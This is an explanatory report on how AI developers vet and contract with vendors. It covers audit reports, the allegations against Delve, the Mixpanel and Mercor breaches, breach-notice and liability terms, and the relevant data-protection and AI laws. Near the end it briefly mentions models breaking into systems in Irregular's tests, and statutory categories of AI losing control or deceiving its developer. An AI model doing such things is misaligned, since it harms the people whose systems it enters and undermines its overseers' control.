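The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2, and only a licensed accounting firm may issue a report. The vendor first chooses which of its products the auditor will examine and against which criteria. It must include security and may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The vendor then describes the system in writing and lists the controls it says it has.

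The auditor designs a test for each control and applies it to evidence from the whole period. If the vendor says it closes a departing worker's accounts within one business day, the auditor can pick a sample from the list of people who left and compare each leaving date with the date the login system shows the account was closed. If one account stayed open for a week, the auditor records an exception.

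The auditor then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to affect the overall opinion. A vendor can therefore receive a clean opinion even though the report lists several failures, which a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss.

The vendor writes much of the finished audit report. It supplies the description of the system and the list of controls, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor contributes the opinion, the tests and their results.

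The vendor chooses which systems the audit covers, so the report can leave out the one that matters most to a particular customer. A labelling firm might include its main platform but leave out a storage area set up for one developer's project, or the machines where its engineers install outside software. The report can also carve out the vendor's own suppliers, so that it names the cloud provider but the auditor doesn't test that provider's controls. A vendor may have an honest reason for a narrow scope, since every extra system makes the audit more expensive. The developer has to compare the systems described in the report with a list of where its own data and keys are.

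To certify a company under ISO 27001, an outside body checks whether the company has a working process for finding security risks, choosing controls to deal with them and reviewing the results. The company writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's 93 reference controls and explains why it has left any out. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It includes the scope of the certification but no test results, so a developer that receives only the certificate learns much less than it would from a SOC 2 report.

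### From "certified" to "secure"

A developer that treats a SOC 2 report as proof that a vendor is secure relies on five claims:

1. The audit covered the systems that hold the developer's data or keys.
2. The vendor described those systems truthfully.
3. The auditor tested the controls independently and found any serious failures.
4. The controls still work as they did during the audit period.
5. Working controls would stop the attacks the vendor is likely to face.

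A developer can check the scope by reading the report, but it mostly has to trust that the vendor's description is accurate. The auditor compares the description with evidence, but much of that evidence also comes from the vendor, for example as screenshots.

Even a careful, independent auditor can miss failures when testing only a sample. If a large vendor closes 5% of departing workers' accounts late and the auditor checks 25 departures, the sample has about a 28% chance of containing no late closures.

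Audit reports also go out of date. If the audit period ends on 31 December 2025 and the next report arrives in March 2027, the developer will be relying on evidence more than 14 months old in the last weeks before the new report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask what has changed since the report, such as new infrastructure or a new security team. Some changes happen too quickly for any yearly audit to catch. For example, LiteLLM relaxed its rule on approving releases a few days before its second compromise, in October 2026.

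The last claim is probably the weakest. The auditor judges whether the controls are suitable for meeting the SOC 2 criteria, but those criteria are general. A vendor whose staff log in with text-message codes can pass a test for a second login factor and still have a login stolen through phishing. An accurate report with no failed tests therefore doesn't rule out the vendor losing the developer's data a month later.

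### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for these audits, of faking much of the process. Two MIT students founded Delve in 2023, and it was soon valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve had certified that LiteLLM's maker complied with certain industry standards, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle.

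In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and had been exposed through a public spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error, but that their reports were valid.

The writer, who uses the name DeepDelver and claims to work for a former customer, analysed the leaked files with people at other customers. *Delve* reports that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same oddly worded sentence about security software. All 259 Type 2 reports gave the same results for four controls, which the auditor supposedly couldn't test because nothing had happened to trigger them, and the sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time. If those results were true, none of the 259 companies had a security incident,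 a significant change of staff or a departing customer during its audit period.

This result would be unremarkable in a single report, because many small companies go three months without losing a customer. If each company independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be less than one in 500 billion.

DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the customer had described its company. An auditor can't reach an independent conclusion about a system before learning what it is. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms then signed reports that Delve had effectively written. One of the firms DeepDelver names, Accorp, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

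Some of the allegations come from DeepDelver's own experience as a customer. DeepDelver writes that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and marked security checks as complete for employees who had done nothing. The price was also a warning sign. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have been paid only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, Delve provided an automated scan instead.

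#### How the buyers' checks performed

DeepDelver's company then used Delve's software to answer security questionnaires from its own customers. The software filled in about 70% of the answers from the company's policies, which described a penetration test and other measures that didn't exist. DeepDelver admits that the company knew this and kept quiet.

The company's questionnaire answers came from its policies, so a buyer that compared the two would have found that they agreed. Some buyers never looked at the SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration-test report or the latest risk assessment, which the company couldn't honestly provide, and it lost several deals while those reviews dragged on. If this account is accurate, asking for the underlying document worked better than the questionnaire or the SOC 2 report.

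Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that "we've turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise", though he hadn't verified the allegations himself. The buyers who never opened the report treated SOC 2 this way.

#### Delve's reply

Delve denies that it fakes reports. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve describes itself as an automation platform that gives auditors access to evidence and prepares a draft report. It says independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. The board minutes and policies are templates, which customers are responsible for correcting.

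On 3 April, Delve's founders called the allegations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". According to Observatorio Global, Delve says someone bought its service under false pretences and took internal data. That account could be true even if the documents are genuine.

Delve explains the shared wording by saying that companies often adopt the same standard controls and that auditors supply the templates. This is a good explanation for the list of controls, which can reasonably be the same for hundreds of small software companies, but a poor one for the results, which should depend on what happened at each company. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim in an earlier Delve article, quoted by DeepDelver, that "no two audit reports are the same".

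Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts. An auditor could have replaced placeholder results with real ones before signing. The final reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether that happened. Development Corporate describes a screenshot of an internal report generator at Delve, but the screenshot doesn't settle this, because Delve says the generator produces drafts.

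#### Where the case stands

TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve has since removed some audit firms from its network for not meeting its standards and offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Kaushik apologised and wrote that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One founder described this as "parting ways".

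No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that customers who relied on flawed certificates may themselves be liable.

Delve has also been sued over the Mercor breach. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that five workers and job applicants accuse Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligence in a proposed federal class action. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants in *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, which may be a separate case.

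The public evidence only weakly links Delve's work to the breach. Nothing published shows that Mercor looked at LiteLLM's certificates before it installed the free software. An honest auditor might have objected to the permanent publishing credentials that the attackers stole, but only if LiteLLM had included its build system in the audit's scope. Even then, the audit could have prevented the breach only if it had led LiteLLM to change that system before attackers first compromised it in March 2026.

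If the allegations are true, developers have less reason to believe that vendors describe their systems truthfully and that auditors test them independently. Either way, a developer still has to consider each report's scope and age, and whether the controls would stop a likely attack.

### Whether audits predict breaches

Researchers can test the value of an audit by checking whether companies with better results later have fewer breaches. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) tested this for American listed companies, which must report on their internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The study matched annual reports from 2005 through 2015 with records of security breaches, then used regression, a statistical method for relating several factors to an outcome, to test whether reported control weaknesses and audit fees helped predict breaches.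 It concluded that the strength of a company's controls was probably a significant factor in whether it had a breach, while the company's size had only a weak effect.

This is some evidence that an audit can detect something relevant to security. But Sarbanes-Oxley concerns the controls behind a company's financial accounts, and its auditors are publicly regulated, so the result may not apply to a small vendor's SOC 2 report. The study also didn't test questionnaires or security ratings.

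A similar study of SOC 2 would need carefully chosen companies to compare. Vendors often buy a report because they want to sell to large companies, and the data they receive from those customers makes them more attractive to thieves. They may also be better at noticing a theft. Certified vendors could therefore report more breaches than uncertified ones even if certification made each of them safer. Companies that study the security ratings they sell also have a reason to publish only favourable results. The most convincing test would use scores fixed in advance, count later breaches from an independent source, and report how many low-scoring companies had no breach.

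### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their reviewers to do

OpenAI seems to want more than a certificate. In January 2026 it advertised for a vendor security manager to examine vendors' architectures, configurations, controls and logs, "moving beyond questionnaires and attestations". Much of that work would use the kinds of evidence near the bottom of the table above, which are the strongest.

OpenAI was looking beyond questionnaires before the Mixpanel incident. In July 2025 it advertised a job with the same title that asked for penetration tests, architectural reviews and interviews as well as questionnaires. OpenAI's *Security Supply Chain Risk Analyst* lists the same duties but places the job in the governance, risk and compliance team, while the January advert refers to a Vendor Security team. OpenAI may have created a new team or renamed an old one. The later advert is more explicit about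 configurations and logs, but the incident may not have caused the change.

The manager's duties in the January advert also include documenting "executive-level trade-offs when security requirements cannot be fully met". So OpenAI evidently expects to use some vendors that don't meet all its requirements. This is sensible if, for example, a cloud provider refuses one clause but offers a good substitute. But outsiders can't assume that every vendor meets the published measures, even if OpenAI has reviewed every vendor.

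Some planned checks are physical. OpenAI's *Third Party Risk Senior Manager, APAC* (2026), posted in February, describes a programme of on-site supplier audits in Asia, with plans for correcting any problems the auditors find. The programme focuses on electronics manufacturers, where an inspector may need to see the production line to judge whether someone could tamper with a device. For an analytics firm, checking the login settings would reveal much more than visiting the office.

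Anthropic plans to automate part of the work. Its *Third Party Risk Analyst, Security GRC* describes an AI agent that collects evidence on vendors and proposes a risk tier for each. Staff check the agent's output, test the agent against past cases and analyse its errors. They spend most of their time on the vendors with the deepest access to Anthropic's data and systems.

An agent like this could make it practical for a developer with several hundred vendors to compare all their reports and flag identical test results. Buyers normally read reports one at a time, but DeepDelver found the repeated text only by comparing hundreds of them. An agent that checks only whether a vendor has sent a report with a clean opinion would accept a template, as a hurried employee would.

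### Inspections that hundreds of customers can share

Vendors can reasonably object to direct inspection. If 500 customers each inspected for two days a year, the vendor would host 1,000 days of inspections, or about four teams every working day. Its security staff would spend their time answering visitors' questions. Visitors who can read logs might also see other customers' data, so the inspections would create a security risk.

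Inspection is expensive for the developer as well. Anthropic's advert offers an analyst between $255,000 and $270,000 a year, so two weeks of the analyst's time costs about $10,000 in salary. Spending two weeks on each of 300 vendors every year would take about 13 full-time analysts. A developer can reduce this cost by inspecting only vendors that hold something valuable. The objection is also weaker for those vendors. A labelling firm may have hundreds of customers, but probably only a few have given it secret instructions for training an advanced model.

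Several customers can share an audit of a vendor. They agree on what to check, one assessor inspects the vendor, and all of them receive the findings. A single SOC 2 audit also serves every customer, but the vendor chooses the scope and pays the auditor, who may lose the work by being too strict. If the customers hire the assessor instead, they can set the scope, and the assessor has less reason to please the vendor.

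Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, have hired one assessor to inspect Mercor and check specifically how its machines installed outside software. If the inspection had cost $60,000, each would have paid $20,000, and Mercor would have had one visit instead of three. The assessor could have given all three the findings on shared systems but sent the details of each developer's projects only to that developer, because sharing those details might have revealed its secrets to competitors.

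When customers share a security assessment of a vendor, a careless assessor misleads all of them. The customers also have to agree on the assessment's scope, and the others may refuse to pay to cover one developer's unusual risks. That developer can ask the vendor for an automatic feed of the settings and access logs for the developer's own data. The vendor has to build the feed only once and can offer it to every customer without letting any of them into the building.

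## What happens when a vendor fails: notice, suspension, termination and liability

Discovering a vendor's failure helps a developer only if the developer can respond. A contract can require the vendor to warn the developer promptly, let the developer suspend the work or end the contract, and make the vendor pay for some of the damage. A prompt warning can help stop a theft that is still going on, but payment may take years.

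### When the notice clock starts

A notice period usually runs from the moment the vendor "becomes aware" of an incident, and the parties can disagree about when that was. Suppose a vendor's software raises an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday and an engineer first reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the vendor became aware on Monday, a 48-hour period ends on Wednesday morning, 111 hours after the alert. A contract can prevent this delay by starting the period when a system raises a serious alert or any employee suspects a break-in. But the developer would then get more false alarms, and the vendor's staff would have to write notices while trying to remove an intruder.

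Delays also add up along a supply chain, because each company's notice period starts only when the company below it reports. The table covers a case in which an intruder breaks into a vendor's subprocessor, every company uses the full time allowed, and the developer has promised its own customers notice within 48 hours, as Anthropic does.

| Who learns | With 48 hours at each of the two tiers | With 24 hours at each of the two tiers |
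|---|---|---|
| Vendor | After 48 hours | After 24 hours |
| Developer | After 96 hours | After 48 hours |
| Developer's customer | After 144 hours | After 96 hours |

A developer that cuts only its direct vendor's deadline to 24 hours may still wait 72 hours for notice, because the subprocessor has its own 48 hours to notify the vendor. The developer could instead require the subprocessor to notify both of them at the same time. With a 48-hour deadline, the developer would then receive notice within 48 hours, regardless of how many firms are in between.

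None of these deadlines covers the time before anyone notices the intruder. If the subprocessor takes 30 days to notice, the developer learns after 34 days under the longer deadlines and 32 under the shorter ones. In that case, better detection would help much more than shorter deadlines.

Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the stolen dataset on 25 November. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 11 November. OpenAI wrote that Mixpanel had notified it of the investigation but didn't say when, so the first warning could have come on 10 November or more than a week later. The terms of the contract aren't public either, so there isn't enough public information to conclude that Mixpanel broke it by reporting late.

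A developer could set separate deadlines, such as 24 hours for the vendor to send the first alert, three days to list the affected systems, and seven days to hand over a copy of the stolen records or explain why it can't. Counted from 9 November, the seven-day deadline would have fallen on 16 November, nine days before OpenAI received the dataset. The vendor may not know by then what the intruder took, so the contract should let it send a partial answer and correct it later.

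Mercor's workers waited much longer for details. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers dated 25 June, describes an intruder who had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. Mercor had emailed workers in early April about an incident under investigation, but it didn't tell them which of their details the intruder had downloaded until the June letter, about 12 weeks after the access ended. Mercor attributed the delay to a careful review of the data. It says it stayed in regular contact with its customers, but it hasn't said publicly when it first warned them.

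OpenAI's 2023 data terms require a vendor to keep sending information after the first notice, including what it has done to contain the intruder, and to provide relevant investigation reports on request. They also restrict whom else the vendor can tell about the breach. It can warn another customer about that customer's own information, but it can't identify OpenAI or describe how the breach affected OpenAI's data. This protects OpenAI's secrets, but it also means that two developers with the same vendor may have to share details of their breaches with each other to discover that one intruder stole from both.

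### Meta's suspension of Mercor

When a developer suspends a vendor, it stops sending data, closes the vendor's accounts or halts the work, but leaves the contract in place. The developer can do this within hours, before it knows what went wrong, and lift the suspension if the problem turns out to be small.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the LiteLLM compromise led to a breach at Mercor. The pause was public by 4 April, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed it to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its current projects while investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment, according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human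 Rights Resource Centre.

Meta eventually ended its paused work with Mercor as part of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor customers in July.

| Developer | Response in April 2026 | Latest known position |
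|---|---|---|
| Meta | Paused the work and investigated | Ended the work |
| OpenAI | Continued the work and investigated | Customer in July |
| Anthropic | Made no public comment | Customer in July |
| Google | Reportedly assessed its exposure | Customer in July |

In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote that the company had served "every frontier lab" over two years, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). That would include past customers such as Meta, so his statement doesn't show which labs were still customers that month.

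Meta's pause and OpenAI's decision to continue could both have been reasonable, though neither company has explained its choice in detail. If OpenAI's graders worked on OpenAI's own platform, continuing might have exposed little new material. Each new Meta project would have added to what another intruder could steal if Meta's instructions were on Mercor's systems. According to Mercor's dates, the intruder lost access on 30 March, so unless Meta stopped before then, its pause could protect only against a new intrusion or one that Mercor had missed.

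A suspension also hurts workers who had nothing to do with the breach. Mercor's graders are generally independent contractors. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, one plaintiff described submitting a new tax form each time she received work through the platform. Workers hired by the project can lose their income as soon as a project stops, usually without severance pay. It is unclear how many people lost work when Meta paused its work with Mercor, or how many of them Mercor moved to other customers' projects.

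Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to financial documents that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. If a developer withholds $3 million of work, contractors therefore lose about $2 million and Mercor about $1 million, so a suspension puts less pressure on the vendor than the size of the cancelled work suggests. A developer could reduce the harm to workers by paying for work already done and for a week or two of cancelled shifts.

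A developer also needs the right to suspend a vendor. If it has promised to buy a minimum amount of work, it may have to keep paying during a suspension unless the contract provides otherwise. Google's supplier terms include a right to suspend access. OpenAI's 2023 terms are narrower, allowing it to take appropriate steps, after reasonable notice, to stop or remedy unauthorised use of its data. This would probably let OpenAI cancel a stolen key but might not let it halt a whole project.

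A suspension clause should also state how the vendor can get the work back. After a breach like Mercor's, the developer might require the vendor to prove that it has replaced its credentials and to have an outside assessor confirm that the intruder is gone. Without such conditions, the vendor can't tell whether repairs would bring the customer back, so it has less reason to spend money on them.

### Whether ending the contract improves security

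OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach. The case for cutting off a failed vendor this way rests on four plausible but uncertain premises: that the breach shows the vendor is riskier than others, that leaving it reduces the developer's exposure, that whatever replaces it is safer, and that the example makes other vendors more careful.

**A breach is evidence of poor security, but repairs can outweigh it.** Suppose half of all vendors are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the rest are careless and have an 8% chance. A vendor that has had a breach is 80% likely to be careless, and its expected risk for the next year is 6.8%. Switching to a vendor that had no breach that year lowers the expected risk to about 4.9%, but staying is safer if the first vendor's repairs cut its risk by more than about 28%. The developer has to check those repairs, because a vendor that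 is about to lose a customer has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

**Leaving a vendor stops it from receiving new data, but data already copied stays exposed.** The people in Mixpanel's stolen dataset were no safer from phishing after OpenAI left. The vendor may also keep its own copies. OpenAI's 2023 terms require a departing vendor to delete or return all of OpenAI's data, as OpenAI chooses, and certify that it has done so. Deleted data must be unrecoverable, including on subprocessors' systems. The terms allow exceptions where the law requires them, and a vendor facing lawsuits may have to preserve some files as evidence. Deleting everything immediately could also destroy the records that show what the intruder took.

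**A replacement vendor may be no better.** It may use the same software or have the same weaknesses. Both the old and new vendors may hold the developer's data while it moves its work. If OpenAI sent the same names and email addresses to another analytics firm, it would be relying on that firm in much the same way. Running its own analytics or no longer sending those fields would be a clear improvement, but OpenAI hasn't said what it did.

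**The threat of losing a customer can deter carelessness, but it can also discourage disclosure.** Suppose a vendor with a $1 million contract finds a small intrusion. If it reports the intrusion, it thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer will leave, for an expected loss of $600,000. If it keeps quiet, it thinks there is a 30% chance that the customer will find out and certainly leave, for an expected loss of $300,000. Reporting the intrusion is cheaper only if getting caught costs the vendor more than another $1 million in penalties or other lost business.

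A contract can reduce this problem by treating a breach differently from a failure to report it. A vendor that had the required controls and reported the breach on time might get a fixed period to make repairs before the developer could terminate the contract, while a vendor that hid an incident could lose the contract immediately. The developer would still need the right to terminate during the repair period if the breach showed that the vendor could never protect the developer's data.

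Mercor's growth suggests that losing one large customer isn't always much of a deterrent. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). It might have grown faster with Meta, but another fast-growing vendor could still conclude from these figures that it would survive a breach.

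It made more sense for OpenAI to end its contract with Mixpanel than it would with many other vendors, because web analytics firms are fairly easy to replace and OpenAI's models could run without one. But sending Mixpanel less data would have removed most of the phishing risk even if OpenAI had kept the contract.

### What a developer can recover

A liability cap limits how much a vendor has to pay if it breaks the contract. Many software contracts set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and many also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose a developer pays an analytics firm $200,000 a year, and a data breach costs the developer $1.5 million for lawyers, investigators and notices to users. With a cap of one year's fees, the developer bears $1.3 million of that. Some contracts set a higher cap for data breaches. With a cap of five times the annual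 fees, the developer would bear $500,000.

Vendors have a fair argument for liability caps. A firm that earns $200,000 from a customer can't sensibly accept unlimited responsibility for that customer's losses, and without a cap it would have to charge far more or refuse the work. But a low cap means the vendor pays for only a small part of the harm its mistakes can cause, so it has less reason to spend money preventing them.

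A repayment clause like OpenAI's lists costs that the vendor must repay, so the parties don't have to argue over whether each one was a foreseeable result of the breach. The clause doesn't cover the loss of a trade secret.

A developer may also want an indemnity, a vendor's promise to pay claims that others bring against the developer, because companies can be sued over data that their vendors held. The online lender LendingTree faces such a suit over the thefts from Snowflake's customers. In November 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let it move the case to private arbitration, because the design of its websites meant that users hadn't validly agreed to its terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. A court could also refuse to enforce a developer's arbitration clause against such claims.

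These promises are worth only what the vendor can pay. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, a data-labelling firm that had worked for both companies, told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama's best-known lawsuits came from content moderators in Kenya and weren't about data security, but a developer with a claim against a firm in that position would normally have to wait with the other creditors and might recover very little.

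Developers can require vendors to buy insurance against such losses. A cyber policy typically covers some of the costs of investigating a breach, notifying people and defending lawsuits. It has a limit and exclusions, and the insurer may refuse to pay if the vendor misrepresented its security when it applied. The limit is a particular problem when a vendor has many customers. If a vendor has a $10 million policy and 50 customers each lose $1 million in the same breach, the policy covers at most 20% of their losses. A developer should ask how large the limit is and how many customers share it.

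### The lawsuits against Mercor

Workers began suing Mercor on 1 April 2026, the day after it confirmed the breach. Contractors filed at least four proposed class actions in federal court in Northern California that month, according to HR Dive. By 23 April there were at least seven in all, including one filed on 21 April by Hausfeld, the law firm that wrote *Mercor Data Breach*.

In *Gill v. Mercor*, one of the first lawsuits, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor failed to require a second login factor, encrypt sensitive data, limit who could open it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. She seeks to represent a class of more than 40,000 people and asks for damages and a court order requiring Mercor to improve its security. These claims are unproven, but if they are true, Mercor lacked several protections that a developer would expect a basic vendor contract to require.

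Other suits make claims about more than the breach. One in Texas also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, along with ten unidentified AI companies. It alleges that monitoring software took screenshots of contractors' computers, and that Mercor gave this material to the AI companies to train their models. If the court allows that claim to proceed, developers could have to defend themselves over how a vendor collected its data. The suit that Bloomberg Law reported relies partly on an Illinois law that requires employers to get consent before AI analyses a video interview.

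Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws. No court appears to have ruled on whether Mercor is liable for the breach, and no settlement appears to be public. In June, Mercor asked a Texas judge to order arbitration in a separate case about whether its workers are employees (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). It may also seek arbitration in the breach cases if the workers in those cases accepted similar terms.

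Even a settlement might cost Mercor little. In a survey of American cases from 2018 through 2021, typical payouts were $1 to $5 per class member, or $40,000 to $200,000 for 40,000 people. Foody said Mercor had gross sales of $250 million in its latest month, which is about $200,000 every 35 minutes. Lawyers' fees and the two years of credit monitoring that Mercor offered could easily cost more than the payouts. The final amount could also be much higher, because the stolen material may include identity documents and recordings of people's faces, which can't be replaced as easily as a password.

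The known plaintiffs against Mercor are workers and job applicants, and no developer appears to have sued. A liability cap might make a suit pointless, and a developer might have to describe its secret methods in court to show what it had lost. A developer may also prefer to keep a supplier it still needs.

### Bargaining power

A developer can turn down a small analytics firm that rejects its terms, because several others sell much the same service. But it has to use that advantage before it signs. If one of its teams buys a tool with a credit card, the developer usually accepts the vendor's standard terms, including the vendor's cap on liability.

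Mercor is larger, but it depends on AI developers, which provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A single developer might struggle to change Mercor's standard practices, since Mercor kept growing after Meta left. Mercor would find it much harder to refuse if several developers asked for the same notice period and inspections. This leverage may not last, because Mercor expects their share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to banks and other large firms.

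Cloud providers and chip makers are in a much stronger position. Few companies can supply computing at the scale a leading developer needs, and software tuned for one kind of chip can take months to adapt to another. A developer that suspended its main cloud provider after a security failure might have to switch off its own products. The provider knows this, so even a contractual right to terminate is a weak threat.

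A developer that uses several providers can more credibly threaten to leave one, because it can move some work to another. But each extra provider that runs a model gives an intruder another place to steal the model's weights. If a provider won't accept stricter duties, the developer can still use protections it controls, such as keeping the encryption keys for stored weights itself. That doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the machine has to decrypt them.

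Even very large buyers find it hard to get some suppliers to change. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published an open letter to its suppliers. He urged software companies to put security ahead of releasing new features quickly, and asked for continuous evidence that their controls worked instead of yearly compliance checks. He wrote that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to temporarily cut off some suppliers while it dealt with the threat.

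JPMorgan's letter didn't bind any supplier. The bank could presumably have imposed stricter terms on its smaller vendors privately, so its decision to publish suggests that it wanted other customers to make the same demands. A supplier that could survive losing one bank may not survive losing most of them. AI developers could try this with their cloud providers, but they also depend on some of those providers for sales, so a public campaign would be riskier for them than it was for JPMorgan.

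## Laws and standards that reach AI developers' vendors

A law can make a powerful vendor accept duties that its customers could never have negotiated, but few laws impose such duties on AI developers' vendors. Most rules written for AI bind the developer and leave the developer to control its suppliers by contract. Several of the best-known security standards are voluntary.

### Data protection law binds vendors directly

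The GDPR puts duties on both the controller (here usually the developer) and the processor (usually its vendor). It can also apply to companies outside Europe that serve people there.

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and it requires a written contract. The processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential, delete or return it when the service ends, and allow inspections. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation to use a subprocessor, must impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor, and remains liable to the controller if the subprocessor fails to meet them. Many of the subprocessor terms in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts therefore restate the law, at least for personal data covered by the GDPR. A small developer can cite Article 28 when a large vendor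 refuses an inspection clause.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the developer and its vendor to take security measures that suit the risk, given the cost and current technology. The article mentions encryption and regular testing but sets no repair deadline and doesn't require a second login factor, so a regulator often decides only after a breach whether the measures were good enough. In March 2025 the UK's regulator fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the health service, about £3.07 million under the UK version of the law. Attackers had got in through an account without a second login factor. It was the regulator's first fine on a processor, and it didn't depend on any customer suing for breach of contract.

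Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to report a breach to the controller "without undue delay" but sets no limit in hours, so a 24- or 48-hour deadline in a vendor's contract is more precise than the law. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. European regulators' guidance treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it, so a slow vendor delays the notice to the regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches.

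These articles cover the kind of data that Mixpanel lost, but not labelling instructions or model weights, which generally aren't personal data. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, partly fills this gap by requiring cloud and data-centre providers to manage security risks, including those from their own suppliers, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A theft of weights from a provider's machines could count as significant if it caused considerable damage.

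### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, limits access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. It bans some transactions and allows others, including many vendor contracts, only if the American company meets federal security requirements. The threshold for a large collection is 1,000 people for biometric identifiers such as face scans, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or names are removed.

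A developer could therefore break the rule by giving engineers in China access to recordings of thousands of Americans' faces through a labelling firm. OpenAI's supplier terms require a vendor with access to such data to guarantee that neither it nor its affiliates are based in one of the six countries or at least half owned from those countries. Staff with access may not be there either, and the vendor must tell OpenAI immediately if any of this changes. These terms rule out some arrangements that the law would allow with safeguards. They also bar the vendor from making covered deals of its own, but set out what the vendor must report if it makes a restricted one, which suggests that OpenAI expects exceptions.

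The rule governs whom a company gives access to by agreement. It has little to do with theft, because a hacker who breaks into an American vendor has no agreement with the vendor.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Neither state law puts security duties on vendors as such. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A cloud provider would qualify only if it trained such a model itself.

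SB 53 reaches vendors indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". A cloud provider's engineers fall into one of these groups, so a developer that keeps weights on rented machines should explain how it protects them there. SB 53 doesn't specify what protection is enough, but the developer must comply with its published framework, so a promise about vendors in it becomes a legal duty to the state.

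A developer can decide which promises go into its SB 53 compliance framework. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote this framework separately from its safety policy. A promise that appears only in the policy might not be enforceable under the law.

SB 53 also leaves out the incidents described so far. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Other categories require harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, a loss of control that hurts someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. No public information suggests that the break-ins at Mixpanel or Mercor, or those by models in Irregular's tests, met any of these definitions. The law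 also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, but giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Its requirement that developers describe how they secure unreleased weights is nearly identical to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows.

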